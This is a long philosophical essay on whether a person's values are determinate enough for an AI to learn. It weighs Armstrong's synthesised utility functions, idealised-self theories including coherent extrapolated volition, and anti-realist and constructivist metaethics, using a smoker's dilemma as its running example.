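Armstrong finds it puzzling that he can call any of the procedure's outputs a disaster. If the output defines what Ana prefers, it apparently can't be bad by her standards, which are the only ones the procedure uses. He answers that some of what people care about does not fit into partial preferences. For example, someone may fear that a future could look wonderful but turn out to be horrible, without being able to express this fear as a comparison between two situations. People can use such concerns to judge a utility function after a machine has built it.

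In the interview he gives a simpler test. A result is wrong from the point of view of the person it started with if it strongly contradicts what she would want. He also says that "there is no ideal outcome to compare with", so more data cannot show whether the procedure's settings are right. These two statements are compatible because Ana's present preferences can rule out many utility functions without identifying a single right one.

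When he first commented on the agenda, Steiner went further, arguing that the utility function exists in the machine's model of a person, not inside the person. Once someone has chosen a procedure and a model, he wrote, no "actual preferences" remain for the machine to check itself against. Armstrong partly agreed, saying this was one reason he wrote of synthesising the function instead of learning it. He also constructs the function because he thinks moral realists have given no effective method for discovering one.

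Steiner then worried about how it would sound to tell the public that humans don't have actual preferences, so the machine will just learn something adequate. Armstrong proposed saying that humans don't have actual *consistent* preferences, so the machine will look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. He offered this as better wording, but adding "consistent" changes the claim. The original wording expresses the construction view, that there is nothing for the function to match, whereas Armstrong's means that Ana still has preferences, which a function can approximate well or badly.

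Armstrong's later remarks fit the second version better. He told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value", but that people have pieces of values defined across many real and imagined situations. He added that these pieces can be extended more or less decently. On this account, the facts about Ana partly settle her values. Two utility functions may both fit everything true of her, even if one puts smoking at weekends a tenth of a point above quitting and the other reverses that order.

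## Whether an idealised self supplies the missing fact

Armstrong does not offer his utility function as a philosophical ideal, so he can let a designer's choices settle whether Ana should quit or smoke at weekends. Many philosophers would instead ask what Ana would want if she were better informed, more reflective or more consistent, because the actual Ana is often tired, craves nicotine and knows only some of the facts. Perhaps her values are what she would want under those better conditions. Philosophers call this way of defining a person's values idealisation. If it works, there is a fact about how Ana ranks health and smoking, even though neither her behaviour nor her present opinions reveal it.

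People often idealise one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, gives a simple case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has hardly helped him. Fred lacks a single fact, and if he had it, he would obviously ask for box B. Ana's case is harder because she already knows that smoking is bad for her, so it is unclear which further facts would settle the matter.

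### Four versions

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with a person, A, as she actually is, and imagines giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances. This idealised adviser, A+, says what she would want A to want if she were to find herself in A's place. What A+ wants for herself doesn't count, because it may not suit A. For instance, A+ wants no more information because she already has all of it. Ana-Plus might have no use for a cigarette, but she would know how strong Ana's craving is and whether Ana could get through a month without the pill. She ranks options by how good they would be for Ana. Strictly speaking, this defines what is good for a person, which can differ from what she values, as when a parent knowingly ruins her health for a child.

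Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, would want him to want clear fluids. According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his condition, including his tastes and what each drink would do to him. Lonnie-Plus's opinion only reflects these facts. In the same way, a perfectly informed physicist might put the probability of some event in a lump of uranium at one fifth, but her judgement doesn't give the event that probability. So on Railton's account, idealising is a way of finding out what is already good for someone.

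Railton's account also explains why another traveller, Tad, who is just as dehydrated as Lonnie, recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Tad wants clear fluids and drinks them, so he recovers because his wants match his interests better. But both travellers want to feel well and differ only in how they go about it, whereas Ana has two aims that conflict. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account has trouble with intrinsic interests, meaning things that are good for someone without reference to any other interest. In Zhuang's view, the account either cannot explain why these interests should have any force for that person or is circular.

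Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) has a shorter formula, on which something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with it as imagination allows. The inputs are our dispositions, and the output is whatever we would then want to want. Ana already wishes that she did not want cigarettes, so the test is whether this wish would survive vividly imagining life without them. Lewis does not assume that everyone has the same dispositions. If people differ, something could be a value for Ana and those like her but not for others.

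Michael Smith requires much more agreement. Smith (1989) proposed a dispositional theory of rightness, which he thought should derive partly from a theory of value like Lewis's. In a 1994 book he treated reasons for action similarly. On this view, Ana has a reason to quit smoking if a fully rational Ana would want her actual self to quit. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has deliberated until her desires are as coherent and unified as possible. Smith argued that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. Those circumstances can include a person's tastes, so Ana's enjoyment of cigarettes may still matter.

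Smith therefore makes uniqueness part of the definition, but a definition cannot guarantee that anything meets it. He was somewhat hopeful because people have settled some moral disputes by argument. If rational people would not converge, his analysis implies that there are no such reasons. On the other versions, disagreement would leave Ana with several answers instead of none.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for an extremely capable AI. The AI would start from everything it knew about people, perhaps including complete readouts of their brains, and work out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that most of these extrapolated people shared. One of the first things it would work out is what procedure people would want in place of the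 one its programmers had written.

Yudkowsky did not expect each person's extrapolation to have a single result, and he named three ways it could be unclear. Spread means the result could vary with chance or with things nobody can predict. Muddle means the extrapolation contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He thought it unlikely that people would discover one grand theory of what to value. Without one, he wrote, "we shall have to find the answer the hard way, by making the decision". That is close to the construction view, although his proposal sounds at first like a way to find out what people really want.

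### Whether one mind could hold all the information

Norlin (1995) says the adviser in theories like Railton's fully comprehends, in imagination as well as intellect, the various ways her life might go. For Ana, these would include never smoking, quitting at thirty, taking the pill and smoking contentedly into old age. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person could not know all her possible lives first-hand, because some experiences depend on not having had others. His best-known example is an Amish life lived in ignorance of what the rest of society offers. An adviser who has already lived in a modern city cannot experience that life as someone who has known no other would. Similarly, an Ana who remembers years of craving can't know what it is like never to have craved a cigarette.

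One remedy Sobel considered is to have the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and regain all the memories at the end. But each life would also change what she cares about. She might find a careful life dull while she is a contented smoker, then think smoking foolish once she lives carefully. When her memories return, she has to judge both lives by some standard, and it is not clear where she would get one that doesn't come from either life.

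Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, and that nobody can have all the relevant characters at once. But an adviser with no particular character has no point of view from which to compare the lives. According to Norlin, Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Ana could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so unlike her should count as her own.

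Railton saw part of this difficulty. He noted that giving someone all that knowledge may disturb the desires being measured, and that the adviser may be unable to set aside her own wishes when she imagines being A. He compared this to the way asking about preferences tends to affect them, and concluded that researchers need a theory of the disturbance. This is a fair reply if there was a definite preference before the disturbance, but the experiments on prices and gambles suggest that sometimes there wasn't one.

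Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything. Ana's choice may depend on only a few possible lives, and she could learn a lot about those by talking to people who have quit. Yudkowsky similarly thought that people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. An adviser who knows less is more plausible, but somebody has to decide how much she should know.

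### The same facts, told differently

J. David Velleman raised a separate problem in 1988, when he criticised Richard Brandt's proposal that rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. The same facts can be presented as figures, pictures or a story, and people respond differently to each. Ana could learn her risk of lung disease from a table or from a film about a man who can't climb his own stairs, and both could be accurate. Vividness alone doesn't determine which presentation she should see, because a film about an evening of smoking with friends could be just as vivid.

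Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, allows for something similar. It considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help her is to work out what she would ask for if someone explained that her preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with the explanation, Arbital suggests falling back on simpler kinds of help, such as giving her what she would pick if offered all three at once, giving her what she would most enjoy, or letting her choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. This is good advice for pizza, but in Ana's case the fallbacks could conflict, since she would most enjoy a cigarette tonight but might not choose a life that includes it from a list of possible lives.

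The order in which Ana hears things could matter too. Suppose she is undecided and talks to a doctor and a friend. The doctor argues that smoking will take away years she would have enjoyed, and that addicts typically use talk of living for the moment as an excuse. The friend argues that a life spent avoiding risks is timid, and that health advice is mostly moralising. Each gives her a reason to dismiss the other. A positive score means she favours quitting, and a negative score means she favours smoking. An argument moves her by 4 points while she is at 0, but by only 1 point once she has taken a side.

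| Order | After the first argument | After the second | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, then friend | +4 | +3 | +3 |
| Friend, then doctor | −4 | −3 | −3 |

In both cases Ana has heard the same two arguments, and she may remember them equally well. Hearing them again doesn't change the outcome. If she is at +3, the doctor moves her to +4 and the friend moves her back to +3. She ends up with a settled view either way, but the two views are opposites.

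If we treated her hardening as a bias and designed the procedure to remove it, each argument would move her by 4 points regardless of what she had already heard, and she would finish at 0, as torn as when she started. Hardening is also not always a bias. If the doctor had shown her that a tobacco company wrote the friend's argument, she would be right to give it less weight.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has put a person through anything like ideal reflection. The nearest evidence is perhaps the auctions of unpleasant sounds, where different starting points led groups to different prices. But the auctions were short and concerned something trivial, so they are weak evidence of what years of careful thought would do. There is no better evidence for the claim that people would converge.

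Railton argues for definite answers by pointing out that we can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more thing. A long series of such steps could lead to A+, provided that their order makes no difference to the result, which Railton admits is a big "if". He adds that people whose beliefs become more alike also tend to become more alike in their desires, so specifying all of an adviser's beliefs might determine her desires as well. But this is only a tendency, and two versions of Ana could agree on every fact about lungs and still want opposite things.

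If they did, Railton could not easily say that one of them had found Ana's real interest. Both began as the same woman, with the same body, tastes and circumstances, and in his theory those facts make claims about her interests true. The same facts can't favour quitting when the doctor speaks first and smoking when the friend does. There would be a fact about where each order leads, but no further fact about which outcome reflects her real interest. Her interest would be indeterminate, not just underdetermined by the evidence, because more evidence about Ana would only confirm that both orders lead where they do.

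### Choosing between procedures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalised this problem in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values. He considers the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have a certain attitude to it after some idealising procedure. The word "because" separates this view from Railton's. If the procedure makes its own output correct, nobody can identify a good procedure by checking whether it gives the right answers. Yet some procedures that could change what Ana wants, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head, are plainly bad.

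Many cases are less clear. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He may regard it as brainwashing beforehand, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. He can predict exactly how the novel would change him and still not know whether his idealised self should read it.

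Carlsmith considers three possible sources of a privileged procedure. The first is the world, which could supply one if full information were enough. Full information corrects mistakes about means. If Ana smokes partly because she thinks her brand is harmless, the truth would remove that reason. But people mostly hope that idealisation will settle conflicts between aims, and if facts alone can't tell Ana how to weigh ease against health now, it is hard to see why having all the facts would. Full information may also require a mind so large that we couldn't understand its advice. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who insists that some unintelligible arrangement of light and tiny machines is far better than a world of happy puppies. Carlsmith has no obvious way to tell whether this being has seen something important or gone astray.

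The procedure could instead come from Ana's present attitudes. Yudkowsky includes this idea when he says the machine should extrapolate our wishes as we wish it to. In one of his examples, Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. The philosopher Sharon Street's constructivism also starts from a person's own evaluative standpoint. If Ana has a firm policy for making up her mind, such as sleeping on a decision and hearing from doctors before salesmen, that policy is a fact about her. Following it would work out what she had already committed herself to, so "finding" seems a fair word.

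But Ana may have no such policy. She trusts her weekly plans when she makes them but not on tired evenings. Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedures should overrule all her other attitudes. If her favourite way of reflecting led to the conclusion that she should stop caring about her family, she could take that as a reason to distrust it. A theory on which her present choice of method decides everything would rule out that criticism.

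The remaining option is to let an idealised Ana choose. Let *f*(*P*) be the procedure she would endorse after going through procedure *P*, and accept *P* only if she would endorse *P* itself, so that *f*(*P*) = *P*. If Ana heard the doctor first, she now thinks he was right, so she will probably approve of having heard him first. If she heard the friend first, she will approve of that instead. Both procedures pass this test, as would sufficiently thorough brainwashing. Requiring a further procedure to check the chosen one doesn't help, because someone could ask for a check on that as well, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop.

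### Agreement, tolerance and choice

A designer could keep only the conclusions that every reasonable procedure supports. Arbital recommends something like this for disagreements between people. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes oppose being destroyed by a machine that makes paperclips, the AI should prevent it, but if their wishes about pizza toppings differ, it should not intervene. The same rule could apply to the different ways of extrapolating one person. Ana would presumably rank lung disease last whether she heard the doctor or the friend first. The procedures lead to different conclusions about quitting, so the rule leaves that question open. The admissible utility functions of the partly determinate view could then be the results of reasonable reflection.

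Agreement of this sort is decent evidence that reflection has found something, since the result doesn't depend on who chose the procedure. But procedures can agree because they share a fault. Suppose a film made everyone who watched it love smoking. Every procedure that required full information would include the film, so they would all conclude that Ana values cigarettes. Carlsmith worries about ideas that could capture every version of a person on the way to full information.

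Someone also has to say which procedures are reasonable. Arbital suggests that if a method found no coherent sense in which people want to survive, someone had probably chosen a silly method. Lewis similarly said that a tie between perfect interpretations would show that we had missed a constraint. This is sensible, because we are surer that Ana doesn't want lung disease than we are of any theory of reflection. But if we use her dislike of lung disease to test the procedures, we must have known about it without them.

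Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. On this approach, reflection finds a set of endpoints, and whoever picks one settles what reflection left open. He also wanted the machine to need less certainty to warn against something than to command it. If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy all of it. For Ana, a modest chance that she would bitterly regret some irreversible treatment could be enough to rule it out, while the machine would need much better grounds to push her into one.

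A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that deferring to reflection is a risk for people with firm convictions. If Ana is already sure that she wants to live to see her grandchildren, she could lose something she cares about by submitting to a procedure that might change her mind. On this reader's account, only someone without firm convictions has nothing to lose, because they learn what they value if all procedures converge, and no endpoint is worse than another if they don't.

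Carlsmith goes further than tolerance. He thinks that even if every procedure led to the same idealised Ana, the actual Ana could look at that person's values and reject them. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain. Carlsmith answered that what the friend would become is one more fact about him, and that he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view people partly create their values by choosing, and they would still have to choose however much they knew about their hypothetical selves.

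This is a good argument against treating an idealised self as an authority, but a weaker argument that there is nothing to find, because a description can be true of someone who rejects it. A jealous man doesn't stop being jealous by denying it. But his jealousy already affects what he thinks and does, whereas an idealised preference may not exist until the procedure has produced it. A lump of clay would become a jug in one potter's hands and a bowl in another's. Both statements are true of the clay, but they don't make it a jug or a bowl now. Fred's wish for box B is different, because he already wanted the diamond and only had to learn where it was. Ana's dislike of lung disease also exists already, but her ranking of quitting and weekend smoking may be something the procedure creates.

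### Looking to evolution instead

Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, finds coherent extrapolated volition too loosely defined, since nobody knows whether the extrapolation has a limit, or whether that limit is unique. For an AI that has to learn what people value, he would instead define human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include liking flowers and mild temperatures, and the sense of fairness that helps people live in groups. The adaptations existed before anyone thought to measure them, so a researcher could be wrong about them.

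Dearnaley expects them to supply only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, which many utility functions fit. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but they give little guidance on matters far from the conditions in which people evolved. Some functions are borderline cases, and people disagree about whether their fit is acceptable. This is very close to the partly determinate view, though Dearnaley reaches it from biology instead of from interpretation or reflection.

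A critic replied that human values conflict, and that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and loyalty to their own tribe. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only the values on which the great majority agree. He also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. Another difficulty is that the definition describes a species, not an individual. Lewis faced a similar difficulty when he let the usual role of a mental state in Ana's kind determine what she wants. If she differs from most people in how she weighs pleasure against a long life, a definition built on what people share will not capture that difference.

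Defining "human values" as evolved adaptations is also a normative assumption, and Dearnaley does not apply it in every case. People evolved to love sugar and fat, which now make many of them ill, so he asks whether an AI should respect that love or the tastes people would have if they had evolved for modern life. He says evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. Where there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more evolved, though perhaps only up to a point. Most of humanity has known tobacco for only a few centuries, so Ana's smoking is one of the cases he would refer to an idealised self.

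## What moral anti-realism implies about one person's values

Moral anti-realism is a claim about morality, so it does not by itself show that there is no fact about what Ana values. If her idealised selves disagree about smoking, a moral truth might break the tie. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths may conclude that nothing can break it, and then that there was never any fact about what she values. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda makes this inference look natural, because it explains the choice to construct a utility function, instead of discovering one, under the label "moral anti-realism".

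### Four combinations

Someone can believe or disbelieve in moral truths that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. They can also believe or disbelieve that Ana has one complete ranking of her options, so there are four possible positions.

| | Ana has one complete ranking | Ana's ranking has gaps |
|---|---|---|
| There are independent moral truths | She definitely ranks health above smoking, and there is a further truth about whether she should | Nothing in her settles the ranking, but there may be a truth about how she should rank them |
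| There are none | She definitely ranks health above smoking, and no independent truth makes this right or wrong | Nothing in her settles the ranking, and no independent truth does either |

Railton comes closest to combining moral truths with a definite answer about Ana, though his theory concerns what is good for her, which can differ from what she values. Kirwin (2023), a realist, holds in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that people discover value in the world rather than create it. She also holds that there are many kinds of value and that some comparisons between them have no determinate answer. Someone who saw those values clearly would presumably have the same gaps in her own ranking.

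The anti-realist Sharon Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun and whose judgements are perfectly coherent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that she denies he is making a mistake. His view of torture is still definite. Armstrong, also an anti-realist, leaves some of a person's values undetermined, because he thinks people have contradictory preferences and no single way of combining them is fundamental.

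Caligula's case shows that "there is no fact about what Ana values" does not follow from "there are no moral truths". He has at least one definite value in a world without independent moral truths, and this description is consistent.

### The missing premise

According to the course handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Street defines normative anti-realism as the view that no normative facts, such as facts about what someone has reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires, approval and judgements about reasons. Some anti-realists think there are no normative facts at all. Others think there are some, but that all of them depend at least partly on facts about attitudes.

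Subjectivism is a simple example of an anti-realist view that allows normative facts. Moberger (2012) describes a version on which moral facts are identical to facts about what individuals want or favour, so smoking might be bad relative to Ana because she is against it. Subjectivists deny independent moral truths, but they still need facts about what Ana is for or against, because without them there would be no moral facts relative to her.

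Error theorists think moral claims are meant to describe independent truths but never do. Their view doesn't require Ana's attitudes to make anything right or wrong, but it does require her to have some. If she thinks she ought to quit, an error theorist will say her belief is false, which presupposes that she has it.

A well-known argument for anti-realism also starts from people's attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution strongly shaped what people care about, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's attitudes to come anywhere near the truth. If realists say that evolution favoured people who could detect the truth, their explanation competes with a simpler one, for example that people who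 cared about their children left more descendants. Even if this argument succeeds against independent truths, it can't show that people have no attitudes, because it is about where those attitudes came from.

The step to Ana would work if what she values depended on moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. Much of what she values doesn't depend on such truths. An interpreter can see that she dreads lung disease without knowing whether it is objectively bad. The dependence is more plausible where her attitudes conflict. Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, an interpreter should represent a person as desiring what she ought to desire. If only a truth about what Ana ought to want could settle whether her craving counts, and there is no such truth, then nothing settles it. Moral anti-realism therefore removes one possible way of filling a gap in Ana's ranking, but it doesn't create the gap,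 and it makes no difference where her own attitudes already settle the matter.

Derek Parfit argued that there are objective truths about what people have reason to want, and that nothing matters if there are none, according to the summary of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of replies to him. A moral realist who agrees with Parfit could grant that Ana's psychology leaves quitting and smoking unranked, and still have a machine aim at whatever she has most reason to want. That target would exist before anyone chose a method, but it would no longer be what Ana values. If she had most reason to quit, that would be true even if she had never cared about her health.

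Moral truth wouldn't have to settle every trade-off either. Parfit (2017) accepts that comparisons of value can be indeterminate or imprecise. He writes that if one option is better than another in one way, and the two are only imprecisely equal in other ways, we can't conclude that the first is better overall. Quitting smoking and smoking only at weekends might be imprecisely equal.

### Armstrong's argument for construction

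Armstrong argues that some theories, including some versions of moral realism, imply that a person has a generally unique utility function to be discovered, but that none of these theories includes an effective method for discovering it. Without such a method, he writes, it would be highly dangerous to assume that finding the function is a process of discovery. He therefore constructs it from the start, using a small number of arbitrary choices.

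Most of this is sound as practical advice. A designer who believes a procedure has uncovered Ana's true values can dismiss any complaint about the result, including hers, and may mistake their own design choices for findings. Armstrong also warns that searching for an elegant function could mean sacrificing genuine preferences. Someone who expects the truth about Ana to be simple will be tempted to ignore whatever doesn't fit.

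But assuming that there is nothing to discover is also dangerous. A designer who is sure of this has little reason to look for mistakes once the procedure has run as intended. If the procedure concluded that Ana would hate the pill when she in fact longed to be free of her cravings, someone should catch the error. The danger Armstrong describes is a reason to leave the question open. Designers can do this by recording their arbitrary choices, checking how much the result depends on them, and treating Ana's objections as possible evidence of error. Armstrong's agenda already includes much of this.

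The argument is much weaker as a reason to think that no unique function exists. Something can be definite even though nobody has a general method for finding it, such as the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A failed search is evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it, and nobody has searched Ana's brain with anything like the tools Lewis imagined. Armstrong may not have intended the stronger conclusion, because he calls the assumption that values are discovered dangerous, not false.

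Armstrong's label also conflates realism about morality with realism about Ana's preferences. He distinguishes the two elsewhere in the agenda, where he writes that the function for an evil person will reflect that evil, so the function isn't meant to match a moral truth.

### What Ana's own standpoint settles

Anti-realists who don't want to rely on arbitrary choices can look for guidance in Ana's own judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes constructivists as accepting normative truths but denying that these hold independently of the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone deciding what to do. In Street's version, something is a reason for Ana if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.

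In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) defines constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint and rejects the usual definition in terms of a procedure. Her view is easy to confuse with the view that a designer's procedure creates Ana's values, but on Street's account Ana has a standpoint before any researcher arrives, and both she and the researcher can be wrong about what follows from it.

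Schwartz and Velasco recount Street's example of a woman who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks she has a reason to buy one anyway, because judging that one has conclusive reason to do something includes judging that one has reason to take any necessary means, even unknown ones. So if Ana judges that she has conclusive reason to quit, and the pill is the only thing that would work, then from her own standpoint she already has a reason to take it, even though she has never considered it.

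The result depends on the pill being necessary. If nicotine gum would work just as well, Street's principle gives Ana a reason to use one or the other, but not the pill in particular. The result also depends on which of her attitudes count. According to *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a summary of one of Street's papers, Street treats desires as conscious whims and distinguishes them from judgements about reasons. A man who values his life has reason to let surgeons amputate a diseased leg, however much he wants to keep it. Ana's craving would therefore count for nothing on its own. But on tired evenings she also thinks she should stop making rules for herself, and that is as much a judgement about reasons as her plan to quit.

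Street suggests that a person facing such a conflict may have an implicit view of how to trade one value against another, or that one judgement may be more fundamental to her. If neither helps, the person may face a real dilemma, though Street thinks many apparent dilemmas come from missing information. Some conflicts may require what Street calls radical choice, a choice based on no reason.

In Street's main example of a more fundamental judgement, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the judgement the woman holds more deeply takes priority. Depth depends on how strongly she holds the judgement and how close it is to the centre of all her judgements about reasons. The judgement about health easily takes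 priority here because so much else in her life depends on her health.

Ana's case is less clear. Her plan to quit is probably more central, since it is connected to her hopes for old age and for her family, but her judgement on tired evenings may be stronger while it lasts. Somebody would have to decide how to weigh strength against centrality, and whether to measure strength at noon or at nine in the evening.

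*Applications in Metaethics* objects more generally that the rule about depth is itself a substantive normative assumption. Street replies that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that we should identify an agent with her strongest and most central values. *Applications in Metaethics* answers that it still takes a normative assumption to say that who she is determines what she has reason to do. This seems right. The rule about depth is a reasonable way of interpreting Ana, but it is another normative assumption that her behaviour and attitudes do not supply.

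In some conflicts, Street's theory has even fewer judgements to derive reasons from. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone at lunch who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She is fully aware of the contradiction. On Street's view, contradictory judgements of this kind don't count as judgements, so they can't give her a reason for either dish. But both dishes are cheap, filling and pleasant, so it seems absurd that she has no reason to choose either.

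Her further judgement that she ought to have lunch gives her a reason to have either the soup or the salad, but not a reason for each, because neither dish is necessary for having lunch. To get a reason for each, Street would need the principle that a person has a reason to take every sufficient means to her ends. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that this principle would also give her reasons to take appalling means, even when she firmly judges that she has none.

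This objection has less force against the partly determinate view of Ana's values than against Street's account of reasons. Having a reason to eat one of two dishes, but no reason to eat either in particular, is like a claim that holds on every admissible utility function even though the functions disagree about the best option. But Street's treatment loses information that Armstrong's keeps, because if neither of Ana's judgements counts, neither does the fact that one was slightly stronger. Ana's conflict is also mostly between judgements made at different times, so each may be genuine when she makes it. That leaves the familiar problem of how to weigh her judgement at one hour against her judgement at another.

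Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks that anyone who values anything must value humanity, so all agents share at least one commitment. If she is right, a coherent Caligula is impossible, and some otherwise admissible functions are ruled out for everyone. That would be an important limit on what anyone could value, but it is hard to see how respect for humanity would settle whether Ana should smoke at weekends.

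### Whether even a taste for ice cream responds to something real

Many moral realists accept that some value comes from people's attitudes, with food as the obvious example. Don Loeb uses this against them in *Gastronomic Realism* (2003), arguing that much of the reasoning philosophers use to defend moral realism works about as well for realism about the value of food. Most people find gastronomic realism silly, so it is awkward for moral realists if the two views must be accepted or rejected together.

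Kirwin replies that gastronomic realism isn't silly. She compares having values to having expertise. If a janitor, a botanist and a detective enter the same study, the janitor may notice a banana skin in the waste paper, the botanist a rare orchid and the detective a possible crime scene, and all of those things are there. Similarly, one person may be good at appreciating peanut-butter-cup ice cream and another at appreciating vanilla. Both flavours are good in different ways, and neither person has to think that hers is better. Someone who dislikes ice cream is missing something, but she isn't mistaken, just as a colour-blind person isn't mistaken about colours she can't see.

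Kirwin can therefore accept that people's reasons depend on their attitudes. Someone who loves dancing has a reason to go to a party, and someone who hates dancing lacks that reason. On her account, though, loving dancing is partly an ability to see the value dancing already has, so the attitude explains the difference in their reasons but doesn't create the value.

She bases this partly on how changes of taste feel. Whisky used to taste like paint stripper to her, but as she learned to tell smoky from peaty, it seemed to her that she was noticing qualities it had always had. She also used to enjoy demanding foreign films but now mostly watches crime series, and she sees the change as losing an ability.

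Smoking makes this evidence look less reliable. Ana's first cigarette probably tasted foul, and later ones came to taste good. Learning to enjoy smoking could have felt just like learning to enjoy whisky, yet most people would attribute a good deal of the change to nicotine. Kirwin accepts that people can see value that isn't there, but Ana can't tell from the feeling of having noticed something whether the value she seemed to notice is real.

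Still, Kirwin only claims that differences in taste are compatible with realism, and she makes a good case for that. Baltzly suggests another explanation for such differences, that people may get different sensations from the same food. If so, people who love cilantro and people who hate it might not disagree about the value of any taste, because they are tasting different things. Bordonaba-Plou (2025), in *Is Gastronomy a Medium for Artistic Expression?*, argues that the supposed contrast between judgements of beauty and mere personal preferences does not hold in many contexts. It is therefore not obvious that even ordinary likings create the value of what people like.

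If Ana likes menthol cigarettes, that is a fact about her whether or not moral realism is true. Moberger notes that Loeb defines realism as the view that there are moral facts independent of our beliefs, and that this definition fails to exclude subjectivism. Similarly, what Ana likes can be independent of what she believes she likes. In *Picky Eating is a Moral Failing*, Brown warns people against announcing that they dislike a kind of food, because tastes are malleable and subject to bias. His warning doesn't assume that taste is completely objective. Ana could likewise be wrong that she would hate a day without cigarettes, even if only her own reactions make her wrong.

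Kirwin's kind of realism would not settle Ana's conflict either. Kirwin thinks that opera has real value and that her socialist commitments also respond to something real, but that learning to appreciate opera fully would weaken those commitments. Ana may likewise be right that a cigarette with friends and a long life are both good, without there being a correct exchange rate between them. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. If Ana's ambivalence is appropriate, a utility function that resolves it leaves out something she is right about.

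### Where realists and anti-realists would act differently

Armstrong says that moral realists and anti-realists may proceed almost identically at first, once a procedure takes people's meta-preferences into account. Realists often have in mind results that would show their theory had failed, and anti-realists still want to simplify and organise their moral intuitions. Both would reject a procedure that recommended giving Ana lung disease.

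A moral realist and an anti-realist can have the same reason to keep searching when Ana's known attitudes don't settle a question. Suppose that one of two irreversible treatments is right for her and worth 1, the other is worth 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing by coin toss is worth 0.5 on average. If a year's research has a 30% chance of finding the answer, waiting is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so waiting is better as long as the delay itself loses less than 0.15. Someone who thinks there is no answer gains nothing by waiting. But the answer could lie in Ana's own ranking, so an anti-realist who holds the determinate view has the same reason to wait as a moral realist. This anti-realist and someone who thinks there is no answer disagree about Ana, not about morality.

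Realists and anti-realists can disagree about people who are coherent, well informed and cruel. Armstrong's procedure removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, such as the belief that trees can think, and keeps those that are merely evil. A realist may regard some evil preferences as factual mistakes too, because they rest on false beliefs about what is worth doing. An anti-realist has no such mistake to correct. Street accepts this consequence even for an imaginary anorexic who values thinness above her own life. If long talks showed that the woman was perfectly consistent and under no illusions, Street writes, we might end up telling her, "Go for it". Real people with anorexia are rarely, if ever, like this.

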